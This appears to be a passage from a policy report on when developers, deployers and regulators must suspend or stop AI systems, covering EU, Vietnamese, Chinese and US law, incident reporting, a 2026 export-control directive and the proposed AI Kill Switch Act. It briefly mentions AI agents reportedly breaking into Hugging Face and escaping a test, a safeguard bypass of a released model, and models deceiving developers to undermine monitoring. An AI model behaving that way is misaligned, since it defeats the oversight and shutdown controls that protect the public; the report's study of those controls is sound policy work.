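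The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to suspend a system if they have "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the developer or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. This threshold is low because deployers don't need proof and nobody has to have been injured. The duty also covers harms that the right to refuse dangerous work leaves out, such as a discriminatory hiring decision. The duty to suspend is less clear when the danger arises because staff ignore the instructions, in which case the deployer is breaking a different rule.

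The developer has more choice. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a developer with reason to think that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The developer may therefore repair the system without stopping it. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. This notice would help hospitals that now have to discover the same fault separately.

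Developers must also report serious incidents. The European Commission (2025) lists four kinds in its draft guidance: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a report within 15 days after the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete.

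Article 73 also bars the developer from investigating by altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause, until it has told the authorities. A manager who would rather patch a system than suspend it may therefore have to notify them first.

### Which EU duties apply now

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the duties were originally due to start.

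| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Build in a stop function (Article 14) | Developer | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Suspend and inform (Article 26) | Deployer | Same dates |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall (Article 20) | Developer | Same dates |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Developer | 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect until the later dates |
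| Restrict or withdraw a model with unacceptable risks (Measure 4.2) | Developers that signed the voluntary code | Now |

The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 73. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so probably no developer has to report under it yet. The Commission had not published its final guidance on these reports by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. By then, only eight of the 27 member states had notified a contact point for supervision, three of them provisionally.

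The European Parliament and Council exempted any high-risk system already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. The developer can keep selling new copies of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. A benefits agency that installs a scoring tool in 2026 could therefore run it for almost four years before the Article 26 duty to suspend applies. An organisation in this position can write the same duty into its own rules now.

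Measure 4.2 covers the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It is part of a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Those who sign promise to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if they have not found its systemic risks acceptable. The weakness, as Perez notes, is that the developer itself decides what is acceptable.

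### Vietnam, China and the American states

Vietnam's AI law has been in force since 1 March 2026. It distinguishes the developer, which builds a system, from the provider, which puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Article 12 requires both to repair, temporarily suspend or recall a system promptly after a serious incident and to notify the authorities (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help put it right. An event counts as serious even if it only poses a risk of significant harm. The law also forbids anyone to obstruct or disable the mechanisms that let people intervene, so an organisation that disconnected a stop button would be breaking the law. Older systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, which is much less than the EU allows.

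China's rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Perez, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and keep the records. The provider must also set security requirements in advance for ending a service, and warn users before ending it. Laws elsewhere rarely require such planning. It is sensible for companion chatbots because users may depend on them.

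American state laws on the most advanced models require developers to report incidents but not to suspend the models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines.

| State law | Main duty after an incident | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
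| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to SB 53; annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find that a developer has no working way to stop its model, but an audit conducted a year after an incident can't shorten it.

In California and New York, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer could report such an incident on time and still leave the model running. California's SB 53 does require developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a developer may be legally bound to halt a system under certain conditions, but only if its framework promises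 to.

Reporting can still lead to a suspension, because an authority or a worried board may intervene. But if a system causes €100,000 of harm a day, as in the benefits example, it can cause €1.5 million of harm before the organisation has to tell anyone outside under a 15-day deadline, or €300,000 under a 72-hour deadline.

California lawmakers have tried to go further. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model fully, to state in advance when they would do so, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The PAUSE Act, a 2026 bill that did not pass, set a much more specific trigger. If a user gave two credible signs of a personal crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to pause the chatbot's replies until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Thirteen statutes on companion chatbots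 in twelve states require a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires the operator to end the conversation.

### Seven binding instruments out of forty

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop provisions in seven. Perez counted provisions that gave an authority the power to order a system or service interrupted, or that required a company to interrupt one or make interruption possible. The count included enacted laws that were not yet in force, but excluded measures that cut off a single user.

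| Instrument | Example of what it can require |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A deployer suspends a risky system |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | A developer or provider repairs, suspends or recalls a system after a serious incident |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A company activates an emergency shutdown at an agency's request, unless it has good cause to refuse |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | A company obeys a minister's order to end a breach of its safety duties |
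| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | A provider stops generating and transmitting illegal content |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | A provider limits or stops a service that poses a major security threat |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A developer revokes the licence of a customer that has disabled the labelling of AI content |

Only the first three apply to a system in operation, while the others stop a service, a flow of content or one customer's use. In the Californian case, the system keeps running everywhere else the developer has licensed it.

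The figure of seven in forty understates how common binding rules are among laws. Twelve of the forty are international texts, technical standards and corporate commitments, most of which could not bind anyone. Another thirteen are chatbot statutes, which are counted separately although they address the same problem. Excluding the twelve and counting the chatbot statutes as one gives seven of sixteen.

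Perez also left out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as vehicle codes, some of which contain strong powers to stop. An organisation should therefore check the rules of its own industry before concluding that it has no duty to suspend a system. None of the seven fully sets out how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when they may restart.

### One incident under two laws

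Suppose an ambulance service uses software to rank emergency calls. One Monday in 2028, a supervisor finds that over the weekend the software marked three callers with stroke symptoms as non-urgent, and that one of them has died. The table shows how the law in the EU and in Vietnam would apply to this incident. It assumes that the software is a new design, first sold in the EU after December 2027, and that the law has not changed since 2026.

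| Time | In the EU | In Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00: the supervisor tells the duty manager | The service knows of a serious incident, and the 10-day limit for a death may start to run | This is a serious incident, and would be even if everyone had survived |
| 08:10 | The service must suspend the software; dispatchers rank calls with printed question cards | The service must record the incident; it may suspend the software, but Article 12 does not require it to |
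| 08:40 | The service informs the developer first, then the distributor and the national authority | The service reports through the national AI portal |
| 10:00 | The developer investigates with the service, informs the authority and preserves the faulty version | The developer and provider must promptly repair, suspend or recall the software and notify the authority |
| Tuesday, 08:40 | If the developer has not answered, the service takes over its reporting duty | The law sets no deadline in hours |
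| Thursday of the next week | Last day for the report on the death, which may be incomplete | The law sets no deadline in days |

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the 24-hour wait for the developer comes from the Commission's draft guidance. Vietnam's law leaves detailed reporting rules to the government.

The main difference is at 08:10, when EU law gives the duty to suspend to the organisation closest to the patients, which can act even if the developer's staff are asleep on another continent. In Vietnam, the duty falls on the companies with technical control, so the software could keep misranking calls until one of them responds, unless the service decides to stop it. Once a company does respond, the Vietnamese approach has the advantage, because that company may be able to suspend the software for every city that uses it. In the EU, one service's suspension doesn't protect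 callers elsewhere, who depend on the developer's corrective action or on their own services suspending the software after a warning.

The duty manager in the EU would have ten minutes to decide whether three calls meet the "reason to consider" standard. An ambulance service should therefore turn that standard into a specific trigger beforehand.

### Reports that become evidence against the reporter

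The ambulance service's report would record when its staff first noticed the problem, what they did and which patients the software had misranked. The dead patient's family could use the report in court, so the service has the same reason to say little that staff have when they face an outside review.

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes this problem for systems that organisations have already withdrawn. The paper calls what remains "AI debris", such as false risk scores in people's files, staff who have lost the skill to do the work and victims without compensation. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments. Frimpong proposes a protocol that includes preserving the system's decisions, reviewing incidents and naming an officer responsible for the remaining risk. The protocol would help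 victims, but organisations that followed it would have to produce the evidence most likely to count against them.

EU law requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. If someone discovers a fault after a year, the records of some people it harmed may no longer exist. An order to suspend a system should therefore include an order to stop deleting its logs.

Frimpong expects few organisations to adopt the protocol voluntarily, since those that followed it honestly would be at a disadvantage to their competitors. Frimpong argues that buyers or regulators would have to demand it and that it would need to come with some legal protection, or only organisations with little to hide will take part. This is plausible, but Frimpong does not test it. One of the paper's two cases, Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, fits the argument because Amazon published no review of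 what went wrong, but companies also keep such reviews private for other reasons.

A company with a legal duty to report incidents can still be tempted to hide them. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost it $2 million in lawsuits and lost business. If it stays silent and someone finds out, it pays the same $2 million plus a fine of $1 million, the most that California can impose for one violation or New York for a first one. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 67% (2 / 3). Legal protection that halved the cost of reporting would lower this threshold to 33% (1 / 3), as would raising the fine to $4 million (2 / 6).

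### What confidential reporting has achieved in aviation

Frimpong claims that aviation's reporting systems work only because the law protects reporters from some of the consequences. The history of the best-known system supports a weaker version of this claim. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

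The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a national scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before it shares the information. The FAA also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and had no violations in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

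The scheme has received more than two million reports, and NASA uses them to warn airlines and airports about hazards. Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for most mistakes they reported promptly. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

These results show that protection can bring in far more information, but not how many accidents it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Voluntary reports also can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it. Frimpong's "only" is also too strong, because American airlines notify investigators of accidents immediately, as the law requires, without any promise of immunity.

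Both schemes also protect individuals, while a duty to report AI incidents falls mainly on companies. A pilot who fears losing their licence and a company that fears a lawsuit both have reason to stay silent, but the company, unlike the pilot, can spread the cost of a lawsuit over its customers and shareholders.

### A safe harbour for prompt suspension

A safe harbour is a rule that spares an organisation some legal consequences if it meets stated conditions. A safe harbour for AI systems could require the organisation to suspend the system promptly and report the fault. Admitting a problem would then carry less legal risk, so a manager would have less reason to wait for certainty. Other customers would hear of the fault sooner, and regulators would learn of problems they could not have found themselves.

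Some laws already limit how suspending a system or reporting an incident can be used against an organisation. US federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a safety measure the defendant took after an injury to prove negligence, so switching a system off should not count as an admission of fault. The internal report that explains the decision has much weaker protection. In Germany, authorities need a company's consent to use its compulsory data breach notice to fine it. The EU AI Act lets authorities consider self-reporting when they set a fine, but it does not promise a reduction.

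The objections are serious. A company that expects forgiveness may test its system less carefully before launch. If the rule also blocked compensation claims, victims would have to bear their losses themselves. A company could even keep a harmful system running for years, suspend it the day before a newspaper exposed it, and still be forgiven.

In aviation, a safe harbour failed because nobody checked that the violation had stopped. Under a separate FAA scheme, airlines can avoid a fine by reporting their own unintentional violations, provided that they end them immediately. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, but Southwest flew the aircraft on another 1,451 flights. This became public after FAA inspectors went to Congress, and Southwest later paid $7.5 million.

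On balance, a narrow safe harbour seems worth trying. It should reduce regulators' fines but leave victims' claims intact. To qualify, the organisation should have to prove with logs that the system is off, preserve the evidence and keep the system off until someone independent approves the restart. It should lose the protection for deliberate concealment or for repeating a fault it had promised to fix.

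The deadline for suspending a system should run from the first credible warning to anyone in the organisation, including frontline staff. If it ran from the day senior management accepted the problem, a company could put off the deadline by keeping its managers uninformed. Robodebt continued for years past the deadline this rule would have set.

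## When a regulator must decide whether to order a stop

If a company keeps a harmful system running, either in breach of a duty to stop it or because it has no such duty, a regulator has to decide whether to order a stop. Its officials lose no sales when a system is shut down, but they have their own reasons to hesitate, and they usually know less about the system than the company does.

### Why officials hesitate

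Officials may be unsure what the law lets them do. Perez points out that a US workplace-safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and can only warn the people there and recommend that the labour secretary ask a court for an order. The US environmental regulator can issue some emergency orders itself, for up to 60 days, when going to court first is impracticable. The EU's Seveso Directive on major industrial hazards goes further, requiring authorities to prohibit a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

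The company holds most of the evidence and employs many of the experts. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. This saved public money and used the best available knowledge, but it left the FAA less able to form its own view when something went wrong. A company can also challenge an order in court within days, and officials who expect to lose may wait for stronger evidence.

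Blame for a mistake also falls unevenly. A company that a regulator stops needlessly knows what it lost and who caused the loss, while people harmed by a late stop may never learn that an official could have prevented it. Suppose an official fears blame for a late stop ten times as much as blame for a needless one. If a late stop would certainly come to light, as after a plane crash, the official will order a stop once the probability of a fault exceeds 9% (1 / 11). With benefits software, there might be only a 5% chance that anyone would trace the harm to the official's delay. The official then gives a late stop half as much weight as a needless one (10 × 5%), and the threshold rises to 67% (1 / 1.5). Neither threshold depends on how much harm the system does, which ought to matter most.

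### Four decisions compared

| Decision | Evidence at the time | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding of the 737 MAX, March 2019 | Two similar crashes, cause not established | One to three days after the second crash | Return to US service after 20 months, with new software and training |
| Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits, October 2023 | Video of one accident, and the company's incomplete account of it | 22 days after the accident | Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide |
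| Recall of Tesla's Autosteer, December 2023 | Hundreds of crashes | 28 months after the investigation began | A software update, with every car still on the road |
| US deepwater-drilling moratorium, May 2010 | One blowout, cause not established | Five weeks after the blowout | A court blocked it within a month |

China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 people. Europe followed on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. All three regulators knew that two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off within five months. That was enough for China to act, but the US regulator, the FAA, still said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It changed its position the next day, when satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the two flights.

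The FAA's delay looks worse when counted from the first crash, which killed 189 people on a Lion Air flight in October 2018. In a risk analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. Grounding the aircraft at that point would have prevented the second crash.

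When California's motor-vehicle department had to decide whether to suspend Cruise's driverless taxis, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, controlled the crucial evidence. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of one of the taxis. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise met department officials the next day, but the department says it did not learn of the dragging from Cruise then and first received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

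Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how it had dealt with regulators. The review, published in January 2024, described an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Cruise staff had planned to show officials the video without explaining it, but poor internet connections disrupted the playback. Nobody pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew of it. The lawyers did not find that staff had set out to deceive the officials. That finding deserves some caution because Cruise paid for the review and, in November 2024, admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators.

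Cruise needed a permit to run driverless cars, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles could suspend that permit for misrepresenting safety information, without first proving how dangerous the software was. Most AI regulators lack this advantage. The department left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in place. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the suspension contributed to a permanent end that the state had not ordered.

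The Tesla recall was much milder. Autosteer keeps a car in its lane, and the federal road-safety regulator concluded that Tesla's safeguards might not keep drivers attentive enough. Tesla disagreed but recalled 2,031,220 vehicles. According to Perez, the recall was a software update that added alerts and restrictions. Owners could keep using their cars and didn't need to visit a garage. But in April 2024 the regulator began investigating whether the update worked, partly because updated cars were still crashing and drivers could reverse part of the remedy. A mild measure is easier to order, but it leaves people exposed if it fails, so the regulator has to check the results.

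The drilling moratorium had the opposite fault. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department had also given the impression that outside engineers endorsed the moratorium, but several of them said publicly that they did not.

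Officials who fear defeat in court may overlook that, after the injunction, the department withdrew its order and issued another to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2013 because the injunction had blocked only the first order, not the department's power to issue a new one. The stop did lead to job losses, though estimates vary widely. A legal study that Perez cites puts the loss at roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast, while government economists expected a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000.

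In the aircraft and drilling cases, regulators acted before anyone knew the cause. The grounding was easier to defend because the aircraft shared a design, so a suspected fault in one was a reason to doubt them all. The same applies to AI systems built on the same model. Systems that only belong to the same category, such as hiring tools, are more like the rigs, so a regulator that wants to stop them all needs evidence about more than one.

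### Capture or honest uncertainty

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Delay alone does not prove capture, because an honest regulator with weak evidence may also wait. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone alleging capture should first establish what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry deliberately caused the shift.

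The FAA's conduct is difficult to classify by that standard. In March 2019 the agency said what evidence it lacked and acted the day that evidence arrived, which suggests honest uncertainty. Its decision to keep the aircraft flying after the December 2018 analysis is harder to excuse, though it expected a repair. A congressional investigation later reported that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts on other safety questions at Boeing's request. This is stronger evidence of capture than the fact that the FAA grounded the aircraft two days after China did.

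To tell an uncertain regulator from a captured one, a reviewer needs the regulator's internal record. An uncertain regulator names the evidence that would change its mind, asks for it and sets a deadline. Signs of capture would include a standard of proof that rises whenever the company meets with senior officials, or tougher treatment of a small firm on the same facts. Staff moves between the regulator and industry are weaker evidence, since specialists in a narrow field have few possible employers.

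Lobbying is not capture either, unless officials or lawmakers give way to it. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the bill would arguably make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. If Congress adopted such a bill over the objections of its own technical advisers, there would be a much stronger case that capture had occurred.

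### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026, American officials quickly ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure operators could use, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company withdrew both models from everyone because it could not check users' nationality.

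The government cited national-security authorities and a demonstrated way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It did not publish the directive, its exact legal basis or a specific finding of danger, so the public knows its reasons mainly through Anthropic. Representative Ted Lieu later gave a more sympathetic explanation, saying that the models' hacking abilities were so advanced that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

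Anthropic complied but objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The lack of demonstrated harm is a weak objection, because a regulator has to act before harm occurs if that harm could be catastrophic. The objection about other models is stronger, because stopping one product achieves little if its rivals can do the same. But outsiders could not check whether other models were comparable without knowing what the government had found.

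The choice of law also seems to have shaped the order. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to technology, but a bypass works for anyone who knows it. As written, the order would have left American users free to exploit the bypass. In practice, it also cut off the cyber-defenders who relied on Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they now needed controls to verify users' nationality. Such controls would make a similar order less disruptive but no better suited to the danger.

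The government began to ease the restrictions in late June and lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Access returned the next day. The directive produced a specific repair in under three weeks, which is a point in its favour. But no published standard set out what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted, or what might get other developers' models suspended.

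Members of Congress from both parties asked the department for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind its decision, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In August, five Democratic senators were still complaining that the standards were opaque, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) reports. The Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks which laws the administration intends to use and which agencies decide. An executive order on advanced AI, signed a week before the directive, had not answered either question.

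Officials also used informal requests. In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, believes this made government approval an established practice. A request is quicker and less damaging than an order, but it leaves no formal decision for the company to appeal or the public to read.

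Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed an industry-wide scale for rating the severity of such bypasses, according to Anthropic's *Newsroom*. A shared scale could give regulators a clear threshold for ordering a stop. They would need to test it themselves first, because the companies proposing it would also be affected by the results.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives to give the government clearer powers. The table sets out the bill's main terms.

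| Question | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Who gives the order? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| On what finding? | That a "covered incident" has occurred |
| What can the order require? | Proportionate action, from blocking particular accounts to shutting the system down |
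| How can the company object? | It can petition the secretary within 48 hours and a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| What are the penalties? | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations |
| When does the order end? | No rule |
| What would permit a restart? | No rule |

A covered incident can be unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. It can also be a loss of control, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, or concealment from a monitor, even if nobody is harmed. Covered companies would have to be able to stop their systems. After an order, they would also have to preserve the model and its records and notify users as far as practicable. The secretary would verify compliance and report to Congress.

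The bill would settle who is in charge, which was unclear in June. It would also let officials choose a milder response than a shutdown, and its quick petition process would give a company a chance to correct a mistake. The secretary would have five days to decide on a petition, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer, the petition would fail, so officials could reject a good argument without giving reasons. The company would then have to persuade the court.

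A greater difficulty is that the secretary must find that an incident *has* occurred, so the bill does not cover a disaster that is about to happen. Incidents during structured testing do not count either. The bill might have covered neither of the summer's two episodes, although its sponsors present it as a response to them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. One could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped. The bypass of Fable 5 had not caused any of the listed incidents, as far as the public record shows.

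The bill may also fail to cover new models. It applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, but only if the company earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exempt a model in the year of its release, when its faults are least understood. The secretary could change the definitions by rule, and Congress could avoid the problem by counting the company's revenue from all its models.

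The maximum penalty for defying an order adds up to $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than this from a model each year would lose less money by paying the penalty than by switching the model off. However, the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the arrangement would still depend on profit-driven companies cooperating. Officials could order and inspect a shutdown, but the company's engineers would have to carry it out.

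In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it fails to pass by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

### Licensing and government evaluators

The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials power to act after an incident. Two newer proposals would also have advanced models examined before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that both proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that neither would override stronger state laws.

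| Proposal | How it would work | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model; independent organisations do the checking | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or external use; the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican |

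The MONITOR Act is attractive because a developer would have to make its case before anyone depended on the model. It would also put the summer's informal approvals on a legal footing. But it would have the drawbacks of any licensing system. Slow approval delays useful models, large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones, and officials may be reluctant to admit that they approved a dangerous product. A review before release also cannot reveal a fault that appears only in use, so the regulator would still have to be ready to suspend a model afterwards.

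In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that the law should require all AI companies to have independent monitors working inside them. The SAFE AI Act would use government staff as the monitors. They could see test results without waiting for a company to volunteer them, which would have helped the Californian officials dealing with Cruise. But monitors who work beside a company's engineers every day may come to share their assumptions, so the regulator should rotate them and have colleagues elsewhere review their conclusions.

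The draft's sponsors say it also includes "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That wording could cover a disaster that has not yet happened. Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency power would start almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model without most of the new measures meant to supply the evidence, much as in June 2026. Congress could reduce this risk by sending in evaluators first and setting detailed standards later.

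Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is a less demanding alternative that sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's activities in response to imminent catastrophic risk, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That version would also have barred states from adding certain duties, but Trahan's November revision would keep state laws that give more protection. None of these proposals had become law by 4 December.

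### Making an order easier to issue and defend

Officials, like managers, are more willing to act early if they have milder options than a total shutdown. The regulators of Cruise and Tesla had such options. For an AI system, the law could let officials block one function or group of users first. The order should state why the milder measure is enough and what result would lead to a full suspension.

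Short orders reduce the cost of being wrong. Suppose that stopping a system costs the public €2 million a day, and that a faulty system would do €1 billion of harm over the next six months. A fixed six-month order costs €360 million whether or not the system is faulty, so it is justified only if the probability of a fault exceeds 36%. Now suppose the regulator orders a ten-day stop and extends it to six months only if an investigation finds a fault. This costs €20 million if the system is sound and €360 million if it is faulty, so the order is justified when:

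p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 20 + p × 360

The threshold falls to about 3%. A judge should also find a ten-day order easier to uphold, especially if the company can get a hearing within that time.

The calculation works only if ten days are enough to find the fault, which is unlikely if the regulator has to negotiate for every log. The law should therefore give officials direct access to the records before any emergency, and an independent copy that the company cannot edit. External auditors can also help, and Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire them by 31 December. Officials should still be able to see the raw data, because an auditor paid by the company has some reason to avoid conflict with it.

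When a stop order expires, the regulator should have to make a new decision and give reasons, but the expiry alone should not bring back a system known to be dangerous. The FAA set no end date when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, and it lifted the order once it could list the corrections each aircraft needed before its next flight. It grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents, and let airlines fly it again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. Neither return had to wait for the accident investigation to finish. An AI regulator could likewise name the test that a repaired model must pass and promise a decision within a set time after the company submits its results.

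The order also has to specify what state the system should be left in. In July 2013 firefighters in Quebec shut down the locomotive of a parked oil train to put out a fire, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running, the air brakes gradually lost pressure. The hand brakes could not hold the train alone, and it rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people. Canada then issued new rules for securing unattended trains. Before ordering a stop, a regulator similarly needs to know which of an AI agent's scheduled tasks will still run, or who will process the next day's claims if a benefits tool is shut down.

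## Training people to stop and judging whether they would

The people who work with an AI system have usually had chances to stop it long before a regulator orders a stop. Authority, triggers and a fallback make stopping possible, but somebody still has to use them. Oil companies, carmakers and airlines have worked for decades on getting people to do so, with mixed results.

### Why riders passed the button at Davis station

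In the escalator death of February 2026, about twelve people walked past Steven McCluskey, and roughly 18 minutes went by before anyone called the emergency number, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Perez recounts that two riders pulled at him briefly before moving on. They were trying to free him but did not press the button that would have stopped the steps.

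The bystander effect is people's tendency to help less when others are present. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, then played the sounds of one of them having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

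However, the victim's chances of getting help may hardly change. If five people each have a 31% chance of going for help and decide independently, the chance that at least one goes is about 84% (1 − 0.69⁵), almost the same as with a single listener. The danger is greater when people can see one another doing nothing and conclude that nothing is wrong.

Later research is more encouraging than the early experiments. Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found a modest bystander effect, which was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten.

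A street fight is loud and obvious, though, and the researchers counted attempts to help whether or not they worked. The two riders who pulled at McCluskey would probably have counted as intervening by a similar measure. *The Unresponsive Bystander* (1970), by Latané and Darley, divides helping into five steps, and a person can fail at any of them.

| Step | At the escalator | In an office with an AI tool |
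|---|---|---|
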